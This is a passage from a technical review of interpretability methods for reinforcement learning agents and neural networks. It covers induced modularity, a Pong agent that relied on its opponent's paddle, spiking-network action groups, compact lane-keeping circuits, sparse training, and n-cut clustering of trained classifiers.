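The project page of *Induced Modularity and Community Detection for Functionally Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* describes an earlier version of the work, in which one module is necessary for moving up and down. Without that module, the agent can still use left and right to approach the goal and avoid obstacles. Disabling the other module has the reverse effect. In this version, the researchers found the modules with a different method, which uses an eigenvector of the network's weight graph, and disabled them by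 setting their parameters to −5. Because both ways of finding modules gave similar results, the finding is less likely to be an accident of one procedure.

This is a double dissociation, but the loss of vertical moves is weak evidence that the module's hidden neurons were involved in vertical movement. The module includes the output neurons for "up" and "down", and setting their parameters to a large negative number will tend to give both actions very low scores, whatever the rest of the module does. Changing just the two output biases could do the same in a network with no modular structure.

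The moves that remain are more informative, because the researchers overwrote hidden neurons as well as outputs and the agent could still navigate along the other axis. In a network without separate modules, that much damage to the hidden layers should have disrupted navigation along both axes. So the hidden neurons in one module were not needed to navigate along the other module's axis.

For some networks, a reader could have worked this out without any intervention. In a network where signals only move forward, a neuron can't affect an output that no path connects it to, so if two modules share no connections, damaging one can't change the scores the other produces. Missing connections are therefore much better evidence than existing ones, since even a strong connection may carry no useful signal. The experiment adds most when a few connections cross between modules, because it shows whether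 they matter.

Saturating one module's neurons is a harsh test of whether the other module depends on it. Suppose a ReLU neuron in the damaged module receives the number −2 because a ball is two cells to the left. If the intervention sets the neuron's weight and bias to −50, its activity becomes 100 − 50 = 50, far above anything it reached in training. A connection of strength 0.1 into the healthy module would then deliver a signal of 5, where it might normally deliver 0.1. If the other axis still works, the connections between the modules must be very weak. If it stops working, the researcher can't tell whether the healthy module depended on information from the damaged one or was overwhelmed by noise. Mean ablation would avoid this problem.

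A different intervention would be negation, which reverses the sign of a module's parameters. Saturation leaves the module unable to select sensible actions, while negation keeps the size of every weight and should, in the simplest case, reverse the module's ranking of actions. A module with two hidden layers has three sets of weights, and three sign changes amount to one. If the activation function is symmetric about the origin and the biases are small, negation therefore flips the sign of every action's score, and an agent that used to walk towards the goal would walk away from it. With ReLU neurons, the scores don't simply change sign, because negation also changes which neurons are active.

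An agent with reversed preferences could do better than one with no preferences. An agent that can no longer move left or right cannot reach a goal in another column, however well it handles the rows, but a negated agent still moves in both directions and may sometimes reach the goal by accident. The drop in return is therefore a poor guide to a module's importance, since it can differ between two ways of damaging the same module.

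The failure rate also needs careful interpretation. Soligo and colleagues found that disabling a module did not increase the failure rate along the remaining axes. But a damaged agent that moves left and right for 100 steps without touching a ball makes no bad moves and earns a return of zero. Such an agent can fairly be described as one that "retains the ability to avoid obstacles", even though it no longer does its job.

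### How much of the division was already in the task

In these tasks, the observations list horizontal and vertical positions separately, and each action moves the agent along one axis. A network that connects the horizontal positions to "left" and "right" and the vertical positions to "up" and "down" is already close to a solution. The tasks are a sensible test of the method because we know what the modules should look like. But success on them doesn't show that the method would find useful modules in a task where nobody knew them in advance. An agent that learned from images would first have to work out where everything was, and it would probably use the same part of the network to do this for both axes.

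Avoiding a ball is not quite so divisible, however. Moving right is dangerous when a ball is one column to the right and also in the same row. A module that sees only horizontal positions can't check the row. Two separate modules can still get this right together, because the agent compares their scores before it acts. Suppose the goal is to the right and the modules work like this:

- The horizontal module gives "right" a score of 3, and subtracts 2 if a ball is in the next column.
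- The vertical module gives "up" a score of 0, and adds 2 if a ball is in the agent's row.

With a ball immediately to the right, "right" scores 1 and "up" scores 2, so the agent goes up. With a ball in the next column but two rows away, "right" scores 1 and "up" scores 0, so the agent goes right. With a ball in the same row but three columns away, the scores are 3 and 2, and the agent goes right. Neither module computes whether a ball is in the way, but the agent acts as if one did because the final comparison combines information from both.

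In a network like that, the two halves of the decision would depend on each other, even though the modules would be perfectly isolated and a drawing of the network would suggest independence. If someone disabled the vertical module, the agent would move into a ball immediately to its right whenever "right" scored above "left". Soligo and colleagues found that the failure rate on the remaining axis did not rise, which is evidence that their agents don't rely heavily on this trick. Their horizontal modules may steer the agent away from any ball in the next column, or they may receive some vertical positions as well.

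A researcher could tell these apart by holding every horizontal position fixed, moving the balls up and down, and seeing whether the agent's preference between left and right changes. This would test the module on observations it might really receive, with all of its weights intact. It would also directly check whether horizontal decisions depend on horizontal information, which is what the label "horizontal module" means.

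The same question affects whether engineers could verify modules one at a time. If the agent relies on the comparison at the end, engineers could prove from the horizontal module alone when "right" gets a high score. To prove when the agent goes right, they would also need to know what scores the vertical module can produce at the same moment.

### The Pong player that watched its opponent

Soligo and colleagues also tried their method on Pong, the video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The agent received the coordinates of both paddles and the ball, and the ball's velocity. Its opponent followed a simple rule of moving towards the ball.

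In an early run, the network formed only one module, which the researchers attributed to the simplicity of the task. So few connections remained that they could see which inputs the agent used. It used the position of the opponent's paddle, but ball velocity and the agent's own horizontal position had no influence. It had also learned to ignore the "stay" action.

That is a problem because the opponent follows the ball. An agent can learn where the ball is by watching the other paddle, and it will play well as long as the opponent keeps following the ball. In the summary of the conference paper, the researchers call this learning "an incorrect proxy" for the real task. They changed the agent's input slightly and retrained it so that it would learn a policy that didn't rely on the proxy.

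*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already described the same habit. It compared agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball with agents trained against one that tracked it only part of the time. Agents facing the perfect tracker often won with the full 21 points after about 6,000 rounds of training. The basic agent couldn't get above 15 points against the part-time tracker, even after 10,000 rounds. The paper suggests that the first group was using the opponent's paddle as an extra sign of where the ball was.

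Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) later confirmed this in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* by making the opponent invisible while it continued to play. Their image-based agents, which had scored well until then, could no longer even catch the ball. The researchers also built agents that choose actions based on a list of readable quantities, such as the vertical distance between two objects. They could correct these agents' behaviour by deleting the opponent's position from the list.

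The Pong case is a good test for methods of explaining agents because importance maps, a popular alternative, fail on it. An importance map highlights the parts of an image that most affect an agent's choice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) point out that maps for Pong agents highlight the ball and both paddles, so the agents appear to attend to everything that matters. They argue that only altering the environment can demonstrate reliance on a shortcut, so they froze the opponent after it returned the ball. This should make no difference to an agent that watches the ball.

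Blüml and colleagues found the same weakness well beyond Pong. They changed 15 Atari games, mostly in ways that simplified them, such as stopping all the cars on a road the player has to cross. People did better on 13 of the changed games. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard image-based agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of them. Agents that received lists of objects generally coped better than an image-based agent trained with the same algorithm, but they still lost a lot of performance when the rules of play changed. So symbolic inputs alone do not prevent shortcuts, which fits the result from Soligo and colleagues' version of Pong.

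The sparse drawing showed conclusively which inputs the agent ignored, because an input with no connections can't affect anything. An importance map can't offer that certainty. The drawing also gave good reason to suspect that the agent used the inputs that remained connected, since every surviving connection adds to the penalty and one that didn't help the agent would tend to disappear.

But that reasoning has exceptions, and the Pong network may contain one. It kept connections from both the horizontal and vertical positions of the opponent's paddle. In the usual form of the game, paddles only move up and down, so the horizontal position never changes. A connection from a constant input adds a fixed amount to a neuron, exactly as a bias does, so it can be useful to the network without giving the agent any information about the opponent. Someone reading the drawing would see two lines from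 the opponent's paddle and might count both as evidence of the shortcut.

The researchers also used only one random seed in the early run, had not tuned the training or applied the pruning step, and got average scores between 3 and 6. They planned to cut the connections from the opponent's paddle to find out how much the agent depended on them. Until someone does that, or freezes the opponent as Blüml and colleagues did, a drawing can show that the agent can use the shortcut, but not how often the shortcut determines its move.

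The explanation relied on the network's small number of connections and its named inputs. Community detection did not contribute, because the network had only one module. If the agent had learned from the screen, no single input would have represented the opponent's paddle, and the researchers would have needed another way to find which neurons tracked it.

### What the authors claim, and what came next

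Soligo and colleagues present modules as a compromise between accuracy and what a person can take in, not as a complete explanation of what an agent does. That seems right, within limits. "This module handles horizontal movement" is an explanation people can use, and it's specific enough for an experiment to prove it wrong.

The label also doesn't show how the module weighs a nearby ball against a distant goal, or what it does when balls are on both sides. If training leaves only a few dozen parameters, someone could probably work that out by following the arithmetic, as Liu and colleagues did for their small formulas. In a larger network they couldn't, so they would have only the label to go by.

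The researchers' claim about scale is the hardest to assess. They say the approach can remain manageable for complex networks and tasks, but their own networks have 64 hidden neurons, and they leave other kinds of network and complex real-world problems to future work. For the method to carry over, the penalty would have to leave a large agent good enough to be worth using, and the task would have to divide into parts that a person can recognise. Pong did not divide this way, even though it is a fairly simple task.

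This work seems to have had little direct follow-up. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists one later paper by Soligo, which is about misalignment rather than modular agents. The most similar paper is *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning*, which gives each action its own group of neurons, but the researchers choose those groups before training.

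## Agents whose sparse or modular wiring is set before training

If a designer reserves one group of neurons for "left" and another for "right" before training, researchers don't have to search for the modules afterwards or run an experiment to label them. Soligo and colleagues had to do both with their grid agents. But these labels only describe what the designer intended, and the choice of action may be computed in another part of the trained network.

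### One group of neurons per action

Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam built agents of this kind in *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning*. Their networks are recurrent and consist of spiking neurons. A spiking neuron adds up the pulses it receives, sends out its own pulse (a spike) when the total is high enough, and then starts again.

In each network, a controller group receives the observation, each action has its own group, and two "latent" groups are meant to hold internal state. On CartPole, the pole-balancing task, the controller has 36 neurons and each of the two action groups has 16. The more activity reaches an action's group, the more likely the agent is to take that action.

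Each connection keeps a fading record of how much its spikes have recently contributed to the chosen action. Connections that contributed become stronger when the outcome is better than the agent predicted and weaker when it is worse.

### Modularity as a short description

To keep activity inside the groups, Ramavarapu and colleagues used the map equation, an alternative to modularity Q. Imagine following activity from neuron to neuron and writing down each step in binary code. If the walk mostly stays inside groups, each group can have its own list of short names, and different groups can reuse the same names, just as different towns reuse street names. The drawback is that every move between groups needs extra code, first to mark the exit and then to name the new group. The average number of bits per step is

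$$L = q\,H(\mathcal{Q}) + \sum_g r_g\,H(\mathcal{P}_g)$$

$q$ is the probability that a step leaves its group, and $H(\mathcal{Q})$ is the average length of the code that names the group entered. For each group $g$, $r_g$ is how often the code uses that group's list, and $H(\mathcal{P}_g)$ is the average length of an entry in that list, counting the exit mark as an entry.

Suppose a walk visits eight neurons equally often. With one list for all eight, describing each step takes 3 bits. With two groups of four, it takes 2.58 bits if one step in ten crosses between the groups, but 3.88 bits if half the steps cross. Dividing the neurons therefore shortens the description only if the walk seldom crosses between the groups.

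Community detection usually takes the graph as given and looks for the division with the shortest code. Ramavarapu and colleagues do the reverse. They fix the division and change the connections until that division gives a short code. Each group receives a signal that represents the price of leaving it:

$$M_g = \log_2 \frac{q\,(p_g + q_g)}{q_g^2}$$

where $p_g$ is the group's share of all activity and $q_g$ is the probability that a step leaves that particular group. In the example with one crossing in ten steps, the price is 4.46 bits per unit of outgoing traffic. In proportion to this price, the learning rule weakens excitatory connections that leave the group and strengthens those inside it. It does the opposite to inhibitory connections.

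The researchers compared three levels of enforcement:

- **Encouraged.** Two neurons in the same group start with a 50% chance of a connection, and two in different groups with a 5% chance. The rule then acts throughout training.
- **Partly imposed.** The network starts in the same way, but without the rule, so learning from reward is free to change the structure.
- **Fully imposed.** There are no connections between groups except those from the controller, and the rule is off.

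### Where separation helped

On CartPole, an agent's return is the number of steps it keeps the pole up, up to 500. The researchers tested three spiking-neuron models and a "flow" version that has no spikes and computes the walk directly. They trained 20 networks from different random seeds in each condition. The table gives the mean return over all 1,500 training episodes.

| Neuron model | Encouraged | Partly imposed | Fully imposed |
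|---|---|---|---|
| Flow (no spikes) | 357 | 336 | 388 |
| Branching | 204 | 117 | 201 |
| Quadratic integrate-and-fire | 168 | 103 | 196 |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 276 | 194 | 271 |

Separation clearly helped the spiking agents learn, although few learned the task well. Only three of the 180 spiking runs met the criterion for solving it, an average of 475 over 100 episodes. In the flow version, the difference between the encouraged and partly imposed networks could easily be chance (p = 0.17). All 20 partly imposed flow networks solved the task, but only 15 of the encouraged ones did.

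The learning rule also had little advantage over leaving out the connections. The fully imposed networks did about as well as the encouraged ones with three of the neuron models and better with the fourth. The fully imposed networks had shorter codes than the partly imposed ones in all four cases, though nothing in their training rewarded a short code. Because the rule was designed to produce short codes, a short code in the encouraged networks is weak evidence of anything beyond the rule's effect.

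The agent acts on the activity in each action group, so a connection from the "left" group to the "right" group turns some of the support for going left into support for going right. Separation may have helped simply by removing such connections, even if the groups only collect activity. Consistent with this, cutting the latent groups' output raised the median return by 47 in one set of networks and 38 in another.

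### Where it made no difference

Ramavarapu and colleagues then put action groups, but no latent groups, into an existing spiking actor-critic agent. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts future reward so that the agent can tell whether an outcome was better than expected. The new actor's final return was higher than the original layered actor's by 25 to 45 on CartPole and by 36 to 41 on LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft. On Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-jointed pendulum, the new actor roughly matched the old one.

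The best level of enforcement depended on the task. Full separation helped most on Acrobot, but part of that gain only made up for the return lost when the researchers changed how the agent picks an action. On LunarLander, all three levels gave similar results. The researchers also varied the chance of a connection between groups from 0 to 50%. The best values were low on every task (0 on CartPole and Acrobot, 2.5% on LunarLander), but returns often rose and fell irregularly across the range.

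The partly imposed networks show how learning from reward affects the groups when nothing preserves them. The table gives the share of the actor's recurrent connection weight that lies inside groups. The last column gives the share expected if connection weight were unrelated to the groups, assuming groups of equal size.

| Task | Before training | After training | Groups ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
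| CartPole | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Acrobot | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| LunarLander | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

On CartPole, learning by itself removed the connections between groups within about 200 episodes. On LunarLander, it nearly dissolved the groups. The final within-group share was slightly above what a network without groups would have, with a modularity Q of about 0.06. Ramavarapu and colleagues call that network "less modular than chance", but they compare it with the starting network, which already had groups built in.

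These LunarLander agents still performed about as well on average as agents with sealed groups. But among the 20 agents, those with more modular wiring tended to get higher returns (the rank correlation between return and the code length of the wiring was −0.79). The researchers don't know why the groups dissolved, but the possible causes they suggest include a penalty on firing rates and the much longer training on this task.

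### What the groups explain

A group of 16 neurons for each action shows which action the network favours, but not why. An ordinary policy network shows the same thing with one output neuron per action. In the LunarLander agents, the groups almost disappeared from the wiring, but every label was still correct, because the labels come from how the program converts activity into actions.

The reasons for a choice lie mainly in the connections from the controller to the action groups. The modularity rule exempts these connections because it discourages connections between groups and would otherwise cut the action groups off from the observation. In the fully imposed CartPole network, all 36 controller neurons connect to all 32 action neurons, making 1,152 connections, more than the 1,024 between the hidden layers of the grid agent before pruning. The researchers also exclude these controller-to-action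 connections when they report how much weight lies inside and between groups. To find out why the agent pushed the cart left, someone would need to work out how these connections respond to the pole's angle and speed, and the division into groups doesn't help with that.

The latent groups have no assigned action, so their role was a real question. As the earlier ablation showed, they could not carry the policy alone. Ramavarapu and colleagues also disabled them in two other ways, with very different results in the flow version:

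- **Cutting their output.** The controller kept sending activity to the latent groups, but it went no further. The median loss of return was between 0 and 18.
- **Removing them.** The controller's activity went to the action groups instead, because the network keeps each neuron's total output constant. The median loss was between 206 and 287.

The latent groups divert activity away from the action groups, and the trained policy depends on how much they divert. Across all the neuron models, the action groups received 8 to 49% of the controller's output with the latent groups in place and 57 to 80% without them. Removal alone would have wrongly suggested that the latent groups compute something important.

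Disabling only one module at a time could also have misled the researchers. In the encouraged flow networks, cutting the output of one latent group lowered performance by 77 points and cutting that of the other lowered it by 117, but cutting both lowered it by only 3. The researchers suggest that the two outputs normally balance each other.

### Nineteen neurons that steer a car

Another way to make a controller readable is to build it from very few neurons. *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed* (2018) borrowed a circuit from the nematode *C. elegans* and trained it to control simple robots. In one test, the circuit parked a rover, and plots of neuron activity along the rover's path showed that certain neurons became active during left turns.

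In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) applied similar ideas to keeping a car in its lane. Their controller has 19 neurons and 253 connections. It receives 32 features from a convolutional network that processes images from the car's camera. Connecting every feature and every neuron to each of the 19 neurons would take 969 connections, so the controller is about 74% sparse.

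*Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (Hasani, 2020), a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier version of this work, describes the design in detail. Twelve "interneurons" receive the features and pass signals to six "command" neurons, which also connect to each other and drive a single "motor" neuron. Before training, a program picks the individual connections at random within this plan. The neurons are "liquid", meaning that each one's reaction speed depends on its input.

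The controller learned by imitation, without any reward. Its training data paired camera images with the path a human driver had taken, and it learned to predict the curvature of that path from the images. The controller is a policy network, but unlike a reinforcement learning agent, it never learned from the consequences of its own steering.

On recorded drives, the small controller's mean squared error was 3.22, compared with 5.19 for a randomly wired version and 5.18 for a fully connected one. This suggests the layered wiring helped, but the errors varied so much between test sets (standard deviations of 3.9 to 5.4) that the comparison isn't conclusive. A standard recurrent network with 64 neurons did about equally well, at 3.17. In tests on a real car, driving on a private road at about 16 km/h, the small controller left the road less often than the larger networks when the researchers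 added noise to the camera images.

### What the researchers saw inside it

Hasani plotted the activity of each neuron along the road. One interneuron was active during left turns and another during right turns. One command neuron was active on straight stretches and switched off during left turns. In IST Austria's press release about the work, *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), Hasani says that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified".

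The plots don't support such a strong claim. They show when a neuron is active, but the car might steer just as well without it. Lane keeping consists almost entirely of turning left, turning right and going straight, so nearly any neuron whose activity follows the steering will seem to have a recognisable role. Hasani also found that a single pattern of joint activity accounted for 92% of the variation across the controller's neurons, compared with 51% in the larger recurrent network. Hasani takes this as a sign that the controller had learned the basics of driving concisely. But if most of the variation follows one signal, the "left-turn" and "right-turn" neurons may largely be responding to it in opposite directions.

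The controller also has only 1,065 trainable parameters, while the convolutional network that feeds it has 79,420, almost 99% of the total. If the car mistook a shadow for the edge of the road, the error would probably arise in the convolutional network. Hasani examined that network with importance maps. They highlighted the horizon of the road, whereas the other networks' maps mostly highlighted the roadside or changed with the light. This is encouraging, but similar maps failed to reveal the Pong agents' reliance on their opponent.

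A later paper, *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022), described individual neurons more specifically. It used decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no tests, to relate a neuron's response to the state of the car. In lane following, that state includes the car's distance from the centre of the lane and its heading error. One neuron provided finer control when the car was to the right of the centre. This description is more informative than "active in left turns" because it gives a prediction for particular positions on the road. The researchers also removed neurons based on what the trees indicated and recorded how the car then drove, an intervention the earlier plots lacked.

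Other follow-up work suggests that sparse wiring isn't necessary for activity of this kind. Farsang and Grosu (2026), in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, trained 19-neuron controllers for lane keeping in which every neuron connects to every other, and measured how closely each neuron's activity followed the steering output. The average correlation was between 0.65 and 0.77 in their two preferred neuron models, and between 0.32 and 0.53 in most of the others. These differences came from the type of neuron, since all the networks were fully connected. Farsang and Grosu mention earlier work in which sparsity improved interpretability, but they didn't test sparse networks.

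Their measure is also a questionable guide to interpretability. A network in which all 19 neurons copied the steering command would get a perfect score of 1, but no one could learn from its neurons why the car turned. They also measured how much importance maps changed when they added noise to the images. A stable map is useful, but it can still leave out what determines the steering.

### What sparsity costs in return

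The networks so far are tiny, so they say little about what sparsity would cost a more capable agent. Graesser, Evci and colleagues (2022), in *The State of Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on 15 Atari games and five simulated robots, with three learning algorithms and at least ten seeds per condition. They compared four ways of making a network sparse:

- **Pruning** starts with a full network and gradually removes the smallest weights during training.
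- **Static sparsity** removes connections at random before training and never changes the choice.
- **Two dynamic methods** start with random sparse wiring and keep replacing the weakest connections. One picks the replacements at random, and the other picks those that the current error suggests would help most.

On average, networks could lose 80 to 90% of their connections with little or no loss of return. Sparse networks usually beat small dense networks with the same number of weights. Pruning often did best, while static sparsity did poorly. There were exceptions, such as the Atari game Qbert, where no method matched the full network at any level of sparsity. The results were less clear for PPO, the algorithm Soligo and colleagues used, because its returns vary more from run to run.

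When Graesser and colleagues gave the actor only 10% of an agent's parameters instead of the usual 34%, return rarely suffered, but giving the critic only 10 to 20% hurt return. This is the most useful result for anyone who hopes to read a policy network, because the actor is that network and is easier to shrink than the critic.

More recent work found that sparsity can improve return. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) trained agents on difficult simulated movement tasks, such as making a humanoid walk and a dog run. They removed connections at random once, before training, the same static method that had done poorly in the earlier study. Smaller agents, with about 4.5 million parameters, gained a little from mild sparsity but got much worse at high sparsity. Larger agents, with about 109 million, kept improving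 as sparsity increased up to 90%, and earned up to 40% more than dense agents of the same size.

Ma and colleagues traced the benefit of sparsity to avoiding problems that large dense networks develop when trained on rewards. In the critic, more and more neurons became almost inactive, and the learning signal faded. Resetting the network during training greatly improved the large dense agents but did not improve the large sparse ones, which suggests that the sparse networks had avoided these problems. The actor showed little sign of them in either case. Much of the gain may therefore come from the critic, which isn't needed to choose actions after training.

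They also found that the weight changes from different training examples conflicted less in sparse networks. This suggests that when a sparse network learns about one situation, it disturbs what it has learned about others less than a dense network does. This result is the closest the study comes to functional modularity, though it doesn't identify which neurons handle which situation.

These results measure performance and don't show that the sparse agents are easier to understand. A reader has to deal with all the connections that remain, whatever the sparsity percentage. At 90% sparsity, a network the size of the grid agent's, with 1,476 parameters, has about 150 left, which fit on a page. The agent with 109 million parameters still has about 11 million, more than twice as many as the dense agent of ordinary size.

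What a missing connection shows depends on why it is missing. In the grid agents, a connection that survived the penalty had probably been useful. When chance or hardware determines the pattern, a connection's absence doesn't indicate that it would have been useless. Chance determined which connections were missing in the agents of Ma and colleagues. *RNM-TD3* (2026) matched the return of dense agents with a pattern designed to suit computer hardware, in which each small block of weights may contain only a fixed number that aren't zero. Patterns that make sense to people don't necessarily work best. *On the Interplay Between Sparsity and Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that wiring based on spatial layout was not the best choice even in tasks that seemed spatial, and that the best pattern depended on whether the hidden weights were fixed or learned.

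## Clusters in the weight graphs of ordinary trained networks

Soligo and colleagues used a penalty to produce modules, and Ramavarapu and colleagues chose theirs in advance. Both approaches change how an agent learns, so neither helps with a network that is already trained. If ordinary training produced clusters, a researcher could divide up any finished network and study the pieces. Filan and colleagues looked for such clusters in image classifiers, starting with fully connected networks in *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). They often found more clustering than chance would produce, but most of the connection weight ran between the clusters. Later tests gave mixed evidence on whether the clusters have distinct functions.

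### Cutting where the connections are weakest

Filan and colleagues score a division of the network with the normalised cut, or n-cut. If $W_g$ is the weight inside group $g$ and $B_g$ is the weight that crosses its boundary, as in the formula for isolation, then for $k$ groups

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{g=1}^{k}\frac{B_g}{2W_g + B_g}$$

The denominator counts edge ends, as modularity Q does, so each term is the share of a group's edge ends that belong to connections leading out of the group. A low n-cut means a clean division, and n-cut divided by $k$ is the average of these shares.

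The earlier two-group graph, with 90% of its weight inside the groups, has an n-cut of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Random placement would give 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Filan and colleagues mostly use 12 groups. With 12 equal groups, random placement gives an n-cut of 12 × 11/12 = 11.

As with Q, finding the best division is computationally hard, so they use an approximate method called spectral clustering:

1. Put the edge strengths in a matrix $A$ and each neuron's total edge strength on the diagonal of a matrix $D$. Then compute the normalised Laplacian, $D^{-1}(D - A)$.
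2. Find the $k$ eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron.
3. Treat a neuron's $k$ numbers as coordinates and group neurons that lie close together.

The method works because strongly connected neurons have similar values in these eigenvectors. If $x_i$ is the value for neuron $i$, the sum of $A_{ij}(x_i - x_j)^2$ over all edges is small. In a network made of two unconnected halves, for example, the sum is zero when every neuron in one half has the value 1 and every neuron in the other half has the value 0.

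The n-cut can still be misleading. Some networks had an n-cut near zero because a few neurons were almost disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues judged that they could learn little about the bulk of the network from these values, so they trained those networks again.

### Comparing a network with its own shuffled weights

A graph with a few large weights and many tiny ones is easier to divide than one with equal weights, even if the large weights are in random places. To control for this, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained network, clustered the result, and repeated this 50 times. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffles, its n-cut must depend on the arrangement of its weights as well as their sizes. A network with randomly arranged weights would pass this test only about 2% of the time.

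They trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and convolutional networks, in which each node of the graph is a channel (a set of neurons that apply the same filter across the image). They trained some networks with dropout, which disables randomly chosen neurons at each training step. They then pruned some networks, removing 90% of the weights. VGG is a deeper type of convolutional network, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The table shows averages over five networks.

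| Network and data | Training | N-cut | N-cut of shuffles | Beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Standard | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| | Pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| | Dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| | L1, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Standard | 10.69 | 10.67 | 0 of 5 |
| | Pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| | Dropout, pruned | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 |
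| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Standard | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
| | Pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| | Dropout | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
| | Dropout, pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

The fully connected networks passed the test whenever they had no penalty on their weights, including on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Pruning lowered their n-cut, and dropout widened the gap between them and their shuffles. The small convolutional networks generally failed, with or without pruning, and VGG passed only with both dropout and pruning.

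Several kinds of network were far less clusterable than their shuffles. The pruned L1 networks are the most striking case, at 10.06 against 2.72.

The shuffling baseline may partly explain these reversals. Shuffling a layer doesn't preserve each neuron's total edge weight, as the random baseline in Q does. If training concentrates the large weights on a few neurons, the network has a dense core that is hard to cut. Shuffling spreads those weights over all the neurons and can leave small clumps that are easy to cut off. A trained network can therefore differ from its shuffled versions because of how its edge weight is distributed among neurons, whether or not it has modules.

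Filan and colleagues also ran a stricter test on some of the fully connected networks to find out whether pruning alone had created the clusters. They shuffled only the weights that had survived pruning, so the pattern of missing connections stayed the same. The trained networks were still more clusterable than these shuffled networks, which were more clusterable than networks shuffled in the ordinary way. So both the choice of surviving connections and the placement of strong weights among them contributed to the clustering.

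### More modular than chance, but not separate

A network can pass the shuffle test without being modular in absolute terms. In the pruned MNIST networks trained with dropout, about 70% (8.35/12) of an average group's connection weight led out of the group, compared with 77% in their shuffled versions. Studying one of these groups alone would miss most of what its neurons receive and send.

The gap between the two ideas is even wider in large networks. Filan and colleagues tested six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and each was more clusterable than at least 99 of its 100 shuffles. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.125, and its shuffles averaged 4.185. The shuffles varied by only about 0.001, so the difference is many times larger than chance would produce, but it is only 1.4%. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut of the six, at 2.91, which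 Filan and colleagues attribute to its modular architecture. Its shuffles, which keep that architecture, scored 2.94.

A network's division into layers can also produce a low n-cut. When Filan and colleagues divided the pruned MNIST networks into two groups instead of 12, the n-cut was about 0.33, meaning that only a sixth of the connection weight led out of an average group. Yet none of the networks had a better n-cut than its shuffled versions. The two groups may have been the early layers and the late layers. If every layer had weights of the same average size, cutting one of these networks between its first and second hidden layers would give an n-cut of 0.34, whatever the network had learned. The results for four, seven or ten groups largely agreed with those for 12.

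Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found similarly modest clustering in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, a later version of their paper on modular training. In a CIFAR-10 classifier divided into two clusters, the share of squared weight inside clusters was 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division.

Ordinary networks could be much more clustered with almost no change in accuracy. Before training, Filan and colleagues randomly assigned each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then strengthened the connections between neurons with the same tag and weakened the rest. After ordinary training and pruning, these networks had an n-cut of 5.75 on MNIST, against 8.88 without the tags, and almost the same accuracy (98.3% and 98.4%). The method increased clustering much less in convolutional networks.

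This result is also a reason not to infer separate functions from clusters alone. The tags were random, so they were unrelated to digits, strokes or any other part of the task. Training may have given each tagged group its own function afterwards, but the low n-cut alone can't establish that.

### Does the task produce the clusters?

If clusters reflect the parts of a task, they should be stronger in networks trained on tasks that have distinct parts. Filan and colleagues tested this with images of two digits side by side. In one version, the digits always belonged to the same class, so a network could get the answer from either half. In the other, the digits were unrelated and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, which should favour processing the two halves separately.

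After pruning, the networks that added digits had an n-cut of 8.46, compared with 9.18 for their shuffles. For the networks given matching digits, the figures were 8.92 and 9.04. With clothing images, the adding networks again differed more from their shuffles, but their n-cut was higher than that of the matching networks (8.64 against 8.45). The structure of the task seems to affect the wiring somewhat, but a researcher could not tell from the n-cuts alone which task had separate parts.

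Another experiment trained networks on a mix of two kinds of image, ordinary digits and sets of vertical lines to count. The n-cuts of these networks fell between those of networks trained on each kind alone. If the mixed networks had formed separate regions for the two kinds, they should have been more clusterable than the others.

The strongest evidence against a simple link between clusters and meaningful parts comes from random data. Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels:

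- **Too many to learn.** With 60,000 images, the networks never did better than guessing. After pruning, none of them beat all of its shuffles.
- **Few enough to memorise.** With 3,000 images and no dropout, all ten networks learned every label, and all ten beat all of their shuffles. Their average n-cut was 8.75, slightly lower than the 8.88 of comparable networks trained on real digits.

Filan and colleagues conclude that clusters come from learning or memorising, not from the training procedure alone. A network that memorises random labels can have clusters as strong as those in a digit classifier, even though random labels have no parts that a person could recognise.

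### What happens when a cluster is disabled

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, studied the function of clusters as well as their wiring. They divided networks with spectral clustering, using either the weights or the correlations between neurons' activities, and split each cluster by layer. They compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

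They looked for two properties. A group is important if the network needs it, and coherent if its neurons respond to related things. They used three main tests:

- **Accuracy drop.** They disabled the group and measured how much accuracy fell. A larger drop means a more important group.
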